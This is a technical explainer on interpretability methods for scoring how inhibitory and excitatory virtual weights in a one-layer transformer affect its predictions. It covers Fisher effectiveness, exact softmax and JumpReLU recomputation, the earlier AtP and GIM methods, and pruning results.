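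Sundararajan and colleagues also criticize DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like $\Delta f$, take a finite step instead of a gradient. These methods calculate differences at each layer and multiply them together on the way back through the network. Finite differences don't obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. The objection would apply to chaining $\Delta f$ through a deep network, but not to Turner and colleagues' use, because their model has a single layer and they never multiply finite differences together.

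### From one feature to the model's predictions

A large $\Delta f$ is unimportant if the feature has little influence on the prediction. Turner and colleagues therefore convert $\Delta f$ into effectiveness, an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities.

Let $v$ be the feature's effect on the logits per unit of activation, with one entry for each vocabulary token. In a one-layer model without normalization, only the unembedding follows the MLP, so $v$ is fixed and equals the feature's decoder vector times the unembedding matrix. The weight contributes $a = v\,\Delta f$ to the logits, and removing the weight subtracts $a$ from them.

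KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in units called nats. It is zero when they are identical. Write $p$ for the output probabilities with the weight in place, $p'$ for those without it, and $\mathbb{E}_p$ for an average over the vocabulary weighted by $p$. Because a softmax produces both distributions, the divergence has an exact form:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-a}\big]$$

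For small $a$, the logarithm is approximately $-\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(a)$. The two averages cancel and half the variance remains. Substituting $a = v\,\Delta f$ and averaging over token positions $x$ in the training data gives the effectiveness of a weight that targets a feature:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\Delta f^2\, \text{Var}_p(v)\big], \qquad \text{Var}_p(v) = \sum_j p_j v_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j v_j\Big)^2$$

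Turner and colleagues write the variance as $v^{\top} F v$, where $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, and call the score Fisher effectiveness.

Variance is the right quantity because softmax responds only to differences between logits. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability and has zero variance. Turner and colleagues also tried $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)v_j^2$, which takes less compute but treats each token separately, so it would give such a feature a positive score. They found that it correlated less well with helpfulness, the measured effect of a weight on the loss, and kept the full variance.

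Suppose the silenced feature from the table would add 0.5 to one token's logit per unit of activation and nothing to the others, and suppose that token has a probability of 0.2. The variance is $0.5^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. With a $\Delta f$ of −2.4, this token position contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.4^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.115$ nats to the average. The exact divergence is 0.141 nats, so the estimate is somewhat low but roughly the right size. The linearized score would have given a contribution of zero.

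Squaring $\Delta f$ magnifies errors in it. For the weight that lifts its feature just over the threshold, the linearized score is four times too small, so the effectiveness would be sixteen times too small. Squaring also removes the sign, so an inhibitory weight gets the same effectiveness as an excitatory one that changes the feature by the same amount. The sign of $w$ still distinguishes them.

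The formula's weakness is that it assumes a small effect on the logits. Suppose the silenced feature would add 2 per unit of activation to the logit of a token that currently has a probability of 0.001. Removing the inhibitory weight would raise that logit by 4.8 and the probability to about 0.11. The exact divergence is 0.109 nats, but the estimate is 0.0115, more than nine times too low. The estimate uses the probabilities from the run with the suppression in place, so a token that the model is successfully suppressing contributes little to it.

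For excitation, the estimate can instead be too high. If one weight contributes 2.4 to an active feature's output, and the feature adds 2 per unit to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 2.88 nats and the exact value is 1.72. A ranking by effectiveness may therefore place some strong inhibitory weights too low, even when the threshold is handled exactly. How often this happens depends on how many weights affect the logits this much, and most individual weights have far smaller effects.

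### The debt to Optimal Brain Damage

Estimating the effect of a removal from second derivatives is an old idea in pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a parameter's saliency as the change in training error caused by deleting it. They judged it "prohibitively laborious" to delete each parameter in turn and measure the error again, even though their handwriting-recognition network had only about 2,600 of them. They approximated the saliency of a parameter $u_k$ as

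$$\text{saliency}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that parameter. The formula assumes that training has converged, so that the first derivative is zero, that the error is roughly quadratic in the parameters, and that the effects of several deletions simply add up.

Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. The predicted error agreed well with the actual error until about 30% of the parameters were gone. The two then diverged, partly because interactions between deleted parameters had become important and partly because the deletions had reached larger parameters, for which a quadratic approximation is poor. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticizes the neglect of interactions. *Optimal Pruning for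 Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) argues that the expansion holds for infinitesimal changes, while pruning often makes large ones.

Effectiveness, unlike saliency, measures how much the model's predictions change, whether or not they are correct. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018), which prunes networks that predict where people look in an image, connects the two measures. One of its two derivations measures the effect of pruning as the KL divergence between the original network's output and the pruned network's. At the unpruned network, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The leading term in its Taylor expansion is therefore quadratic, and the coefficient is the Fisher information.

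This derivation doesn't require the network to have converged, so it suits Turner and colleagues' model, whose training loss was still falling when they stopped training it.

But neither version of the older method would detect silencing. Applied directly to a virtual weight, the Fisher estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(s\,w)^2\, \mathbf{1}(f > 0)\, \text{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

which is effectiveness with the linearized score in place of $\Delta f$. JumpReLU is flat below its threshold, so its second derivative there is zero as well as its first, and going to higher orders doesn't help. Turner and colleagues' formula picks up silencing because it uses a different method for each of the two nonlinear functions between the weight and the output. It recomputes the threshold exactly and applies the quadratic approximation only to the final softmax, which has no flat region of this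 kind.

### Which weights, and at what cost

Turner and colleagues divide their model's roughly 331 million virtual weights into six families according to what they connect. Two of these target features, and only they receive the recomputation described here:

- Tokens→Features weights run directly from the current token, or from its position in the text, to a feature.
- Tokens→OV→Features weights run to a feature from a token or position that an attention head is attending to.

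Based on the model's dimensions, these two families contain about 105 million weights, just under a third of the total. The other four families target logits or attention scores and need different formulas. All the features are in the same MLP layer, so none of the six families connects one feature to another. The suppression that Turner and colleagues could measure in features therefore always comes from tokens and positions. In a deeper model, a feature in an earlier layer could suppress a feature in a later one, and the formula for $\Delta f$ would be the same.

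The recomputation is more expensive than the linearized version because the score no longer factors. With linearized scores, $w$ can come out of the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s^2\, \mathbf{1}(f > 0)\, \text{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

A program can keep a running total of the bracketed statistic for each pair and multiply by $w^2/2$ once at the end. It can't do this for the counterfactual version, because the size of $w$ determines whether the feature crosses its threshold on each token. The program has to evaluate JumpReLU separately for each weight on each token.

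When a weight's source is inactive, removing the weight doesn't change the feature ($\Delta f = 0$), so the program can skip the pair. This keeps the computation manageable, because the amount of work depends on the number of active sources rather than the size of the weight matrix.

The Tokens→Features matrix connects 5,120 possible sources (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to 4,096 target features, for a total of about 21 million weights. Only one token and one position are active at any point in the text, so the program needs 8,192 evaluations per token, 2,560 times fewer than if it checked every weight.

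The saving is much smaller for weights that pass through attention. For these weights, the source's activation is the total attention that a head gives to a token or position, and softmax gives some attention to every earlier position. Halfway through a 1,024-token text, as many as 1,024 of the 5,120 sources may be active for each of the model's four heads, so skipping the inactive ones might reduce the work only about fivefold. Turner and colleagues wrote a dedicated GPU routine for these sources.

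The remaining factor, $\text{Var}_p(v)$, depends on the feature and the token but not on the source, so the same value applies to every weight into that feature. The calculation uses only forward passes, and one pass over the data is enough for all the weights. Turner and colleagues ran it on about 537 million tokens. Different machines can process different parts of the text and add up their totals afterwards.

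Turner and colleagues don't expect the measure to scale well to frontier models. The larger transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model illustrate the problem. They have up to 10 million features, of which around a hundred are active at each token position. Skipping inactive sources would reduce the possible pairs from about 100 trillion to about a billion per token, even before counting connections through attention. Over hundreds of millions of tokens, that would still require more than 10^17 evaluations. The program would also need to store a running total for every pair whose source had ever been active.

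## Suppression of attention and of output tokens

Four weight families in Turner and colleagues' model don't target features. The QK weights raise or lower attention scores, and the other three raise or lower output-token logits. Attention scores and logits have no threshold, but both pass through a softmax, which can hide suppression almost as thoroughly as a threshold can.

### Removing one contribution from a softmax

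Write $z_k$ for the inputs of a softmax and $e^{z_k}/Z$ for its shares, where $Z$ is the sum of all the $e^{z_k}$. Suppose a weight contributes $s\,w$ to entry $j$, which has a share of $p$. Removing that contribution multiplies $e^{z_j}$ by $e^{-sw}$ and leaves every other term of the sum unchanged. Since $e^{z_j}$ equals $pZ$, the new total is $Z' = Z - pZ + pZe^{-sw}$. Dividing by the old total gives

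$$r = \frac{Z'}{Z} = 1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})$$

and the new shares are

$$p'_j = \frac{p\,e^{-sw}}{r}, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{r} \quad \text{for every other entry } k$$

For an inhibitory weight, $s\,w$ is negative and $r$ is greater than 1. Removing the weight increases the suppressed entry and shrinks all the others by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same.

The effect on entry $j$ is simplest in terms of log odds:

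$$\log\frac{p'_j}{1-p'_j} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - s\,w$$

A contribution always shifts the log odds by the same amount, but the change in the share depends on the starting point. Removing a contribution of −4 raises a share of 0.9 to 0.998 and a share of 0.0001 to 0.005. Both changes are small. The second entry would have almost no share even without the contribution, much like a feature that is already below its threshold when an inhibitory weight pushes it lower. Large changes occur when an entry has a small share only because of the weight.

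### Keeping attention away from a position

A QK weight connects the token or position a head attends from with one it might attend to. When both are present in the text, the source activation $s$ is 1, and the contribution to the attention score is the weight times a scaling factor. In this model the factor is 1/8, so a QK weight of −32 contributes −4.

Suppose a head gives a position $k^*$ 0.01 of its attention, and a QK weight contributes −4 to that position's score. Then $r = 1 - 0.01 \times (1 - 54.6) = 1.536$. Without the weight, attention to the position would be $0.01 \times 54.6 / 1.536$, or about 0.36.

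A linear estimate uses the slope of the softmax, which for a single entry is $A(1-A)$, where $A$ is the attention it receives. Here the slope is 0.0099, so the predicted rise is 4 × 0.0099, or about 0.04, whereas the actual rise is 0.35.

The linear estimate shrinks toward zero as suppression gets stronger, though it doesn't reach exactly zero as it does below a JumpReLU threshold. For a position that would receive half of the head's attention without suppression, a contribution of −2 lowers the share by 0.38, while the linear estimate of the drop is 0.21. A contribution of −8 lowers the share by 0.50, but the estimate is only 0.003.

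Unlike JumpReLU, the softmax is flat at both ends, so a linear estimate can also understate excitation. If a contribution of +4 keeps a position at 0.99 of the attention, removing that contribution would lower the position's share by 0.35, but the linear estimate of the drop is again 0.04.

Turner and colleagues write the change in the whole attention pattern with a single factor:

$$\Delta A_k = A_k - A'_k = \alpha\,\big(A_k - \mathbf{1}_{k = k^*}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r-1}{r}$$

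If an inhibitory weight were removed, every other position would lose a fraction $\alpha$ of its attention. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.35.

The effect of such a shift depends on what the positions contain. Let $v_k$ be the vector the head would add directly to the logits if it gave all its attention to position $k$, and let $\bar v$ be the vector it adds under the actual pattern. Removing the weight changes this direct output by $\alpha(v_{k^*} - \bar v)$, so shifting attention between positions with the same content does not change this output.

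The head also affects the logits through the MLP's features. Let $u_k$ and $\bar u$ be the corresponding vectors of inputs to the features, $M$ a mask that equals 1 for each active feature and 0 for each silent one, and $D$ the matrix of the features' effects on the logits. The effectiveness of a QK weight is then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\alpha^2\,\text{Var}_p\big(v_{k^*} - \bar v + D\,(M \odot (u_{k^*} - \bar u))\big)\Big]$$

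where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the formula squares $\alpha$, replacing it with its linear estimate of 0.04 in the example would make the weight's effectiveness about 76 times too small.

The softmax step is exact for a single use of a weight, but three approximations remain. The most important for suppression is the mask $M$, which keeps each feature active or inactive as it was in the original run. Suppose that full attention to $k^*$ would give a feature 3 more units of input than it gets now, and that the feature has a pre-activation of 0.2 and a threshold of 1. Removing the QK weight would raise the pre-activation by 0.35 × 3 to about 1.25, and the feature would fire. The formula assigns this effect a value of zero because the feature is inactive in the original run. It therefore misses cases where a QK weight silences a feature by reducing attention to the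 token that the feature responds to, although the same calculation recovers silencing when the weight targets the feature directly.

In another approximation, Turner and colleagues treat each occurrence of a repeated token as independent. All the occurrences use the same QK weight, so ablating it should change all their scores at once. Suppose a token occurs five times, each time with an attention share of 0.01 and a contribution of −4. Removing the weight raises the token's total attention from 0.05 to 0.74. Treating the occurrences separately gives each a gain of 0.35, for a total gain of 1.73, which is impossible because attention shares sum to 1.

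The resulting effectiveness can be too low or too high. If the weight is weak, five occurrences together shift the head's output about five times as far as one does, so the squared effect is about 25 times as large, but adding up five separate scores gives only 5 times as much. For the strong weight in the example, the sum is slightly too high. Weights that carry information through attention to features or logits don't have this problem, because $s$ is then the head's total attention to the token across all its positions.

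The third approximation drops the covariances between features, and between the direct route and the route through features. If the direct route raises a token's logit and a feature lowers it by the same amount, the logit doesn't change, but the estimate still counts both effects.

### Two other corrections for attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already recomputed the softmax in *AtP* to correct errors in attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate model run for every component, and they count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying each component's change between two prompts by the gradient at its original value.

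The shortcut often fails for queries and keys, which feed straight into the attention softmax. If a position receives almost all or almost none of a head's attention, the gradient there is close to zero, even if the key from the other prompt would change the pattern completely. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the new attention pattern exactly and use gradients only from that point on:

$$\text{score} = (A^{\text{patched}} - A)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

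where $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of the model's behavior, in their tests the negative log probability of the correct next token.

Patching one key changes only one score in each attention pattern, so the other positions stay in the same proportions to each other. The change in the pattern is $A^{\text{patched}} - A = \alpha(\mathbf{1}_{k^*} - A)$, where $\mathbf{1}_{k^*}$ is 1 at the patched position and 0 elsewhere. The same identity gives the formula for QK weights. Recomputing every pattern for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, and the identity reduces this to the square. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

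Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects by patching components one at a time and compared the resulting ranking with the estimated one. One pair of prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. In the largest model, plain attribution patching ranked many influential queries and keys far too low. Replacing many of these components changed the attention pattern substantially, which suggests that the softmax caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax removed most of them.

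They also found a failure unrelated to flat regions. A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, and a small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. To correct this, they repeat the gradient calculation once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results. The full method, AtP\*, includes both this correction and the softmax correction. For sets of many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over prompts reduces it.

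These tests are good evidence that a linear approximation to attention misses important components in ordinary models. They are weaker evidence about the size of the missed effects, because Kramár and colleagues evaluated rankings and did not test the accuracy of the estimated sizes. They used only a few prompt sets and a single family of models. The method scores a whole query or key rather than one weight, and like activation patching, it misses suppression that works the same way on both prompts. It is linear after the softmax, so, like the formula for QK weights, it underestimates the contribution of a silent neuron that would start firing under the new attention pattern.

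*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that exact recomputation can't solve. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that contain the same information. Lowering either score moves attention to the other position, so the output doesn't change unless both are lowered. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It happens inside a single softmax and involves no later component.

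They show that the gradient vanishes in this situation. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of an output logit with respect to the attention on position $k$. The derivative with respect to one attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every position with substantial attention has the same $g$, all the large terms are zero. The factor $v_{k^*} - \bar v$ in the formula for QK weights is zero for the same reason. Both zeros are correct for a single score, since removing it leaves the output unchanged. They are misleading only when used to judge whether the positions matter together.

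Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), estimates the joint effect instead. On the backward pass, it divides the scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax (a temperature of 2). This flattens the attention pattern, so that positions with different content get a larger weight in the sum and the differences no longer vanish. If two identical positions each have 0.495 of the attention and a third, different one has 0.01, the flattened pattern gives the third about 0.07. GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, and it halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together.

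Flattening should also make suppressed positions more visible. If a position has 0.01 of the attention and one other position has the rest, a temperature of 2 raises the 0.01 to about 0.09, where the softmax is much steeper. However, Edin and colleagues designed the adjustment for redundant positions, and it doesn't calculate what any particular weight suppresses. They chose the temperature by how well it worked on two datasets.

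GIM did well at finding the connections responsible for a behavior on MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark for interpretability methods. One MIB score takes the sign of each attribution into account and is higher when the selected connections reproduce the behavior well. Averaged across four models and several tasks, GIM scored 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient-based version. Integrated gradients was the best competing method with results for every model and task. On a second score, which ignores the sign, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at separating positive from negative contributions, which would be useful for studying inhibition, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

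The benchmark also includes three cases in which exact patching of each connection was computationally feasible. Exact patching scored slightly higher than GIM in one case (2.30 vs. 2.24) and lower in the other two (1.21 vs. 2.02 and 0.85 vs. 2.47). Measuring each connection's effect exactly is therefore not enough to find the best set of connections, presumably because the effects interact.

It is less clear how much of GIM's advantage comes from the softmax adjustment. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three modifications in turn, but only on the less compute-intensive task of scoring input tokens. They measured how far a prediction falls when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the rule that halves gradients cut this figure for Gemma 2 2B from 0.59 to 0.09, while removing the softmax adjustment cut it only to 0.53. For four other models,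 removing the adjustment changed the figure by between −0.01 and +0.05. On a second measure, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, all five models did slightly worse without the adjustment. The adjustment seems to help, but less than the other two changes.

Edin and colleagues found more direct evidence that redundant positions are common. They searched the most important 1% of attention weights and found cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on cutoffs they chose to get a countable set. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their adjusted gradients tracked the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did.

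They acknowledge that researchers don't always want a joint estimate. If an intervention would change only one attention score, the individual effect is the right one to estimate. For a single inhibitory QK weight, recomputing the softmax measures this effect directly, and GIM is more useful for finding which parts of a model to examine.

### Lowering the probability of a token

Weights that target logits are easier to score, because only the final softmax lies between them and the prediction. Such a weight may come from the current token, from a feature, or from a token that a head attends to. In each case it contributes $s\,w$ to the logit of one output token $j$. With $p$ now standing for that token's probability, the general formula for effectiveness reduces to

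$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

Here $w$ stays outside the average, as it does with linearized scores, so the calculation is cheap.

Helpfulness, the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated, has an exact formula for these families. The loss on one prediction is $\log Z - z_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. Removing the weight always changes the first term by $\log r$. If the suppressed token is itself the correct one, its logit changes as well, by $-s\,w$. Averaging over the data gives

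$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

The weight from "IN" to "utions" raises the logit of a token that never follows its source. By this formula, such a weight can only be harmful, because $\log r$ is then always negative. An inhibitory weight between the same two tokens could only be helpful.

If a weight cuts a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, which takes a contribution of about −4.6, then $r$ is 1.98. Removing the weight raises the loss by $\log 1.98$, or 0.68 nats, when some other token comes next, and lowers it by 3.9 nats when the suppressed token does. The weight therefore improves predictions on average if the suppressed token comes next less than about 15% of the time.

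The exact change in the model's predictions uses the same ratio. The KL divergence from the original output to the ablated one is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \log r + p\,s\,w$$

If the token comes next exactly as often as the model predicts, the helpfulness formula averages to this divergence, which can't be negative. An inhibitory weight can therefore raise the loss only where the model already underestimates how often the token will appear.

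In the example, the exact divergence is 0.64 nats, while the effectiveness formula gives 0.10. The error grows as the token becomes less probable. Each token in the following table would have a probability of 0.5 without the weight:

| Probability with the weight | Contribution | Estimated effect (nats) | Exact effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
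| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

As the weight gets stronger, the exact effect levels off just below 0.7 nats, because the suppression has almost nothing left to remove. The estimate rises at first and then falls toward zero, because its factor $p(1-p)$ uses the probability that the suppression has already lowered.

Excitatory weights with the opposite effect score much higher. If a contribution of +4.6 raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the estimate is 2.64 nats and the exact divergence is 1.61. The exact values for the excitatory and inhibitory weights differ by a factor of 2.5, because KL divergence weights each token by its original probability and is not symmetric. The estimates differ by a factor of 25, ten times the exact ratio.

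This underestimate follows from the formulas in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, though the paper doesn't discuss it. When Turner and colleagues pruned weights, ranking them by effectiveness worked better than ranking them by size in every group except the negative weights from features to logits. That exception is consistent with the underestimate but could have other causes.

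For weights that target logits, the underestimate is easy to avoid, since $\log r + p\,s\,w$ is exact and needs only quantities that the helpfulness formula already uses. Like recomputing features, using this expression takes more compute because $w$ can't be factored out of the average. For weights from the current token and position, it would also require 8,192 evaluations per token of text.

### Silent features that favor improbable tokens

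The previous section gave an example of the same underestimate for a weight that silences a feature. The size of the error depends on what else in the model promotes the feature's tokens.

Suppose a feature adds 2 to one token's logit per unit of activation, and an inhibitory weight silences the feature, changing its activation by $\Delta f = -2.3$. The weight then lowers the token's logit by 4.6, as in the previous example. If no other part of the model promotes the token, its probability may be 0.01 with the feature silent and 0.5 with it active. The estimated effect is again 0.10 nats, and the exact effect is again 0.64 nats.

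Suppose other parts of the model also support the token, so that it has a probability of 0.2 even while the feature is silent. For the same $\Delta f$, the estimate is 1.69 nats and the exact effect is 2.11, an error of only 20%. The estimate is least accurate for a token that depends mainly on the silenced feature. It would make the second weight's effect 16 times as large as the first's, but the exact effects differ by a factor of about 3.

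When a feature promotes many tokens equally, the variance depends on their combined probability. A feature for Chinese text that raises the logits of hundreds of characters could have a reasonable variance even if each character had a probability of only 0.001. But if an inhibitory weight kept the feature inactive and the characters' combined probability was 0.001, the estimate would be far too low.

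These conclusions are inferences from the formulas, and Turner and colleagues did not measure how often such cases occur in their model. Effectiveness is an average over the training text, so a weight that suppresses a token thoroughly in some contexts and mildly in others may still score high because of the mild ones. The weights most at risk of a low score are those that suppress their target almost completely wherever they act.

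The exact calculation also takes more compute for features than for logits, because it would need a new sum over the 4,096 vocabulary tokens for each different value of $\Delta f$. A practical compromise would be to compute it only for weights that silence a feature with a large effect on the logits.

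## Results from a one-layer language model

Turner and colleagues scored every virtual weight in a transformer small enough to make this possible. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 8.32, so the weights together lower the loss by 4.94 nats per token.

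### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each stage of a layer, which makes every component's effect depend on everything else in the stream. Turner and colleagues left out this normalization, so each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the paths. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

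The sizes of the six weight families follow from the model's dimensions:

| Family | Source | Target | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | current token or position | output token | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | feature | output token | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | attended token or position, for each head | output token | 83.9 |
| Tokens→Features | current token or position | feature | 21.0 |
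| Tokens→OV→Features | attended token or position, for each head | feature | 83.9 |
| QK | pair of tokens or positions, for each head | attention score | 104.9 |

The expansion turns each parameter into more than 100 weights on average, so training can't set the weights independently. Over about 537 million tokens, nearly 5% of the weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero.

Another advantage of a one-layer model is that its tokens and logits already have a clear meaning, because each corresponds to a vocabulary entry. If a weight between a token and a logit makes no sense, a badly trained transcoder can't be the reason.

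### When large weights do little

For example, the interference weight from "IN" to "utions" acts when the model has to predict the "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path from the current token and position contributes most to " Mrs", attention contributes most to "ely", and the MLP contributes most to "ATION". "E" is not the top token for any of the three, but all of them raise it enough to give it the highest total.

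The "utions" weight is the largest from "IN" to any logit, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Other paths lower the logit of "utions" so far that removing the weight hardly changes the output. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped from the top and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

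This is the intended result for an interference weight, but the inhibitory weights that suppress "utions" also get low scores, because they too target an improbable token. A low score alone doesn't distinguish a weight that has no useful effect on an improbable token from one that makes the token improbable.

The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to its effectiveness. For one feature, which responds to Chinese text, sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the top of the list. Its largest positive weights raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower those of tokens such as " European" and " fran". Another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves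 those weights down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

### A feature that depends on inhibition

The newline feature, number 1254 in the transcoder, is the clearest example of suppression in the experiment. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated declaration blocks, such as lists of class members in Java or C#. It fires on newlines in these blocks and much more weakly on some other whitespace tokens.

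The feature's largest positive weights from the Tokens→Features family all come from positions, which suggests that the feature responds to certain places in a text. The newline token has a small positive weight, ranked among many other weak positive weights. Whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. It would be hard to guess from this list that the feature detects newlines.

The position weights are misleading because position reaches the feature by two routes, directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts: the 31 with the strongest activations, 120 others in which the feature was active, and 120 random ones. When one input rises by 1 unit, the other falls by about 1 (fitted slope −0.993, $r^2$ = 0.912), so their sum is roughly constant. Even at its largest, the sum supplies only about 30% of the input that the feature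 needs to fire.

With position accounted for, only tokens can explain when the feature fires. Write $b$ for the feature's bias, $P$ for the nearly constant input from positions, and $w_{\text{token}}$ for the direct weight from the current token. The feature fires if

$$\text{attention input from tokens} > \theta - b - P - w_{\text{token}}$$

A negative direct weight increases the right-hand side, so the feature needs more attention input to fire. Newlines and other whitespace tokens in code attend to similar earlier tokens, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them, so the direct weights determine which whitespace tokens activate the feature.

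Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the threshold be 1, the bias −9, the position input 2, and the attention input 9. On a newline with a direct weight of 0.5, the pre-activation is 2.5 and the feature fires. On a whitespace token with a direct weight of −6, the pre-activation is −4 and the feature does not fire. Without that weight, it would be 2 and the feature would fire. The weight's score is −2 by recomputation and zero by linearization.

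In the actual model, the newline weight and the negative whitespace weights are the most effective and most helpful direct weights into the feature. Helpfulness is calculated by removing a weight and measuring the loss, without the approximations used for effectiveness. The helpfulness result therefore confirms that the inhibition improves the model's predictions.

The example shows less about the position weights. Each position occurs only once in a text of 1,024 tokens, so averaging over all tokens gives its weight a low effectiveness whether or not another input cancels it. Removing one position weight also leaves the opposing input in place. Ranking the weights by effectiveness would not have revealed the cancellation, which Turner and colleagues found by plotting the two inputs against each other.

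### Pruning, and the one family where size works better

To test the ranking on the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Almost half of the weights are therefore unnecessary, and the first 70% removed account for about 0.2% of the 4.94 nats. The loss rises much more steeply after that. Predictions are much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, about as many as the original model has parameters.

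Removing the smallest weights first gave a higher loss at every level of pruning than removing the least effective first. Turner and colleagues also pruned each family of weights separately, treating positive and negative weights as separate groups. Ranking by effectiveness worked better than ranking by size in every case except the negative weights from features to logits.

The underestimate for improbable tokens could explain this exception. Pruning by effectiveness might remove a weight that suppresses its token almost completely before one that suppresses its token only mildly, while pruning by size would probably keep the stronger weight.

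However, the same formula applies to negative weights that reach the logits from tokens, either directly or through attention, and effectiveness did better than size in both of those families. The underestimate would have to be worse for features, which is possible because it grows with the size of the contribution. A token's activation is 1 and a head's attention to a token is at most 1, but a feature's activation has no upper limit.

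Another possible explanation is that size is an unusually good guide in this family, as it was for the Chinese feature. Turner and colleagues tested neither explanation. Reranking these weights by the exact KL divergence would show whether the approximation is at fault.

### How much of the effect is inhibitory

Summed over the whole model, the positive weights have an effectiveness of 3.62 nats and the negative weights 1.59 nats, or about 31% of the total. A method that ignored the negative weights would miss a substantial part of what the weights do, but this share is not a good measure of how much suppression there is.

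One reason is that the estimate tends to be too low for strong inhibition and too high for strong excitation. Another is that the sign of a weight into a logit or attention score is partly a matter of convention. Adding the same constant to all 4,096 weights from one token to the logits would turn some negative weights positive without changing any probability. A feature's threshold is fixed, so the sign of a weight into a feature has a definite meaning. But the two sums combine all six families, so they don't show how much of the 1.59 comes from weights that silence features.

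### Helpful and harmful weights

Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have required too much computation, so Turner and colleagues took two samples and ablated each weight in them across a billion tokens. They needed this much data because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Removing even a weight that is clearly helpful on average lowers the loss on many batches of text.

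The first sample, of 1,111 weights, deliberately included many of the most effective ones. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training would be expected to produce this pattern, because it strongly corrects a weight that does a lot of harm and barely corrects one that does almost nothing.

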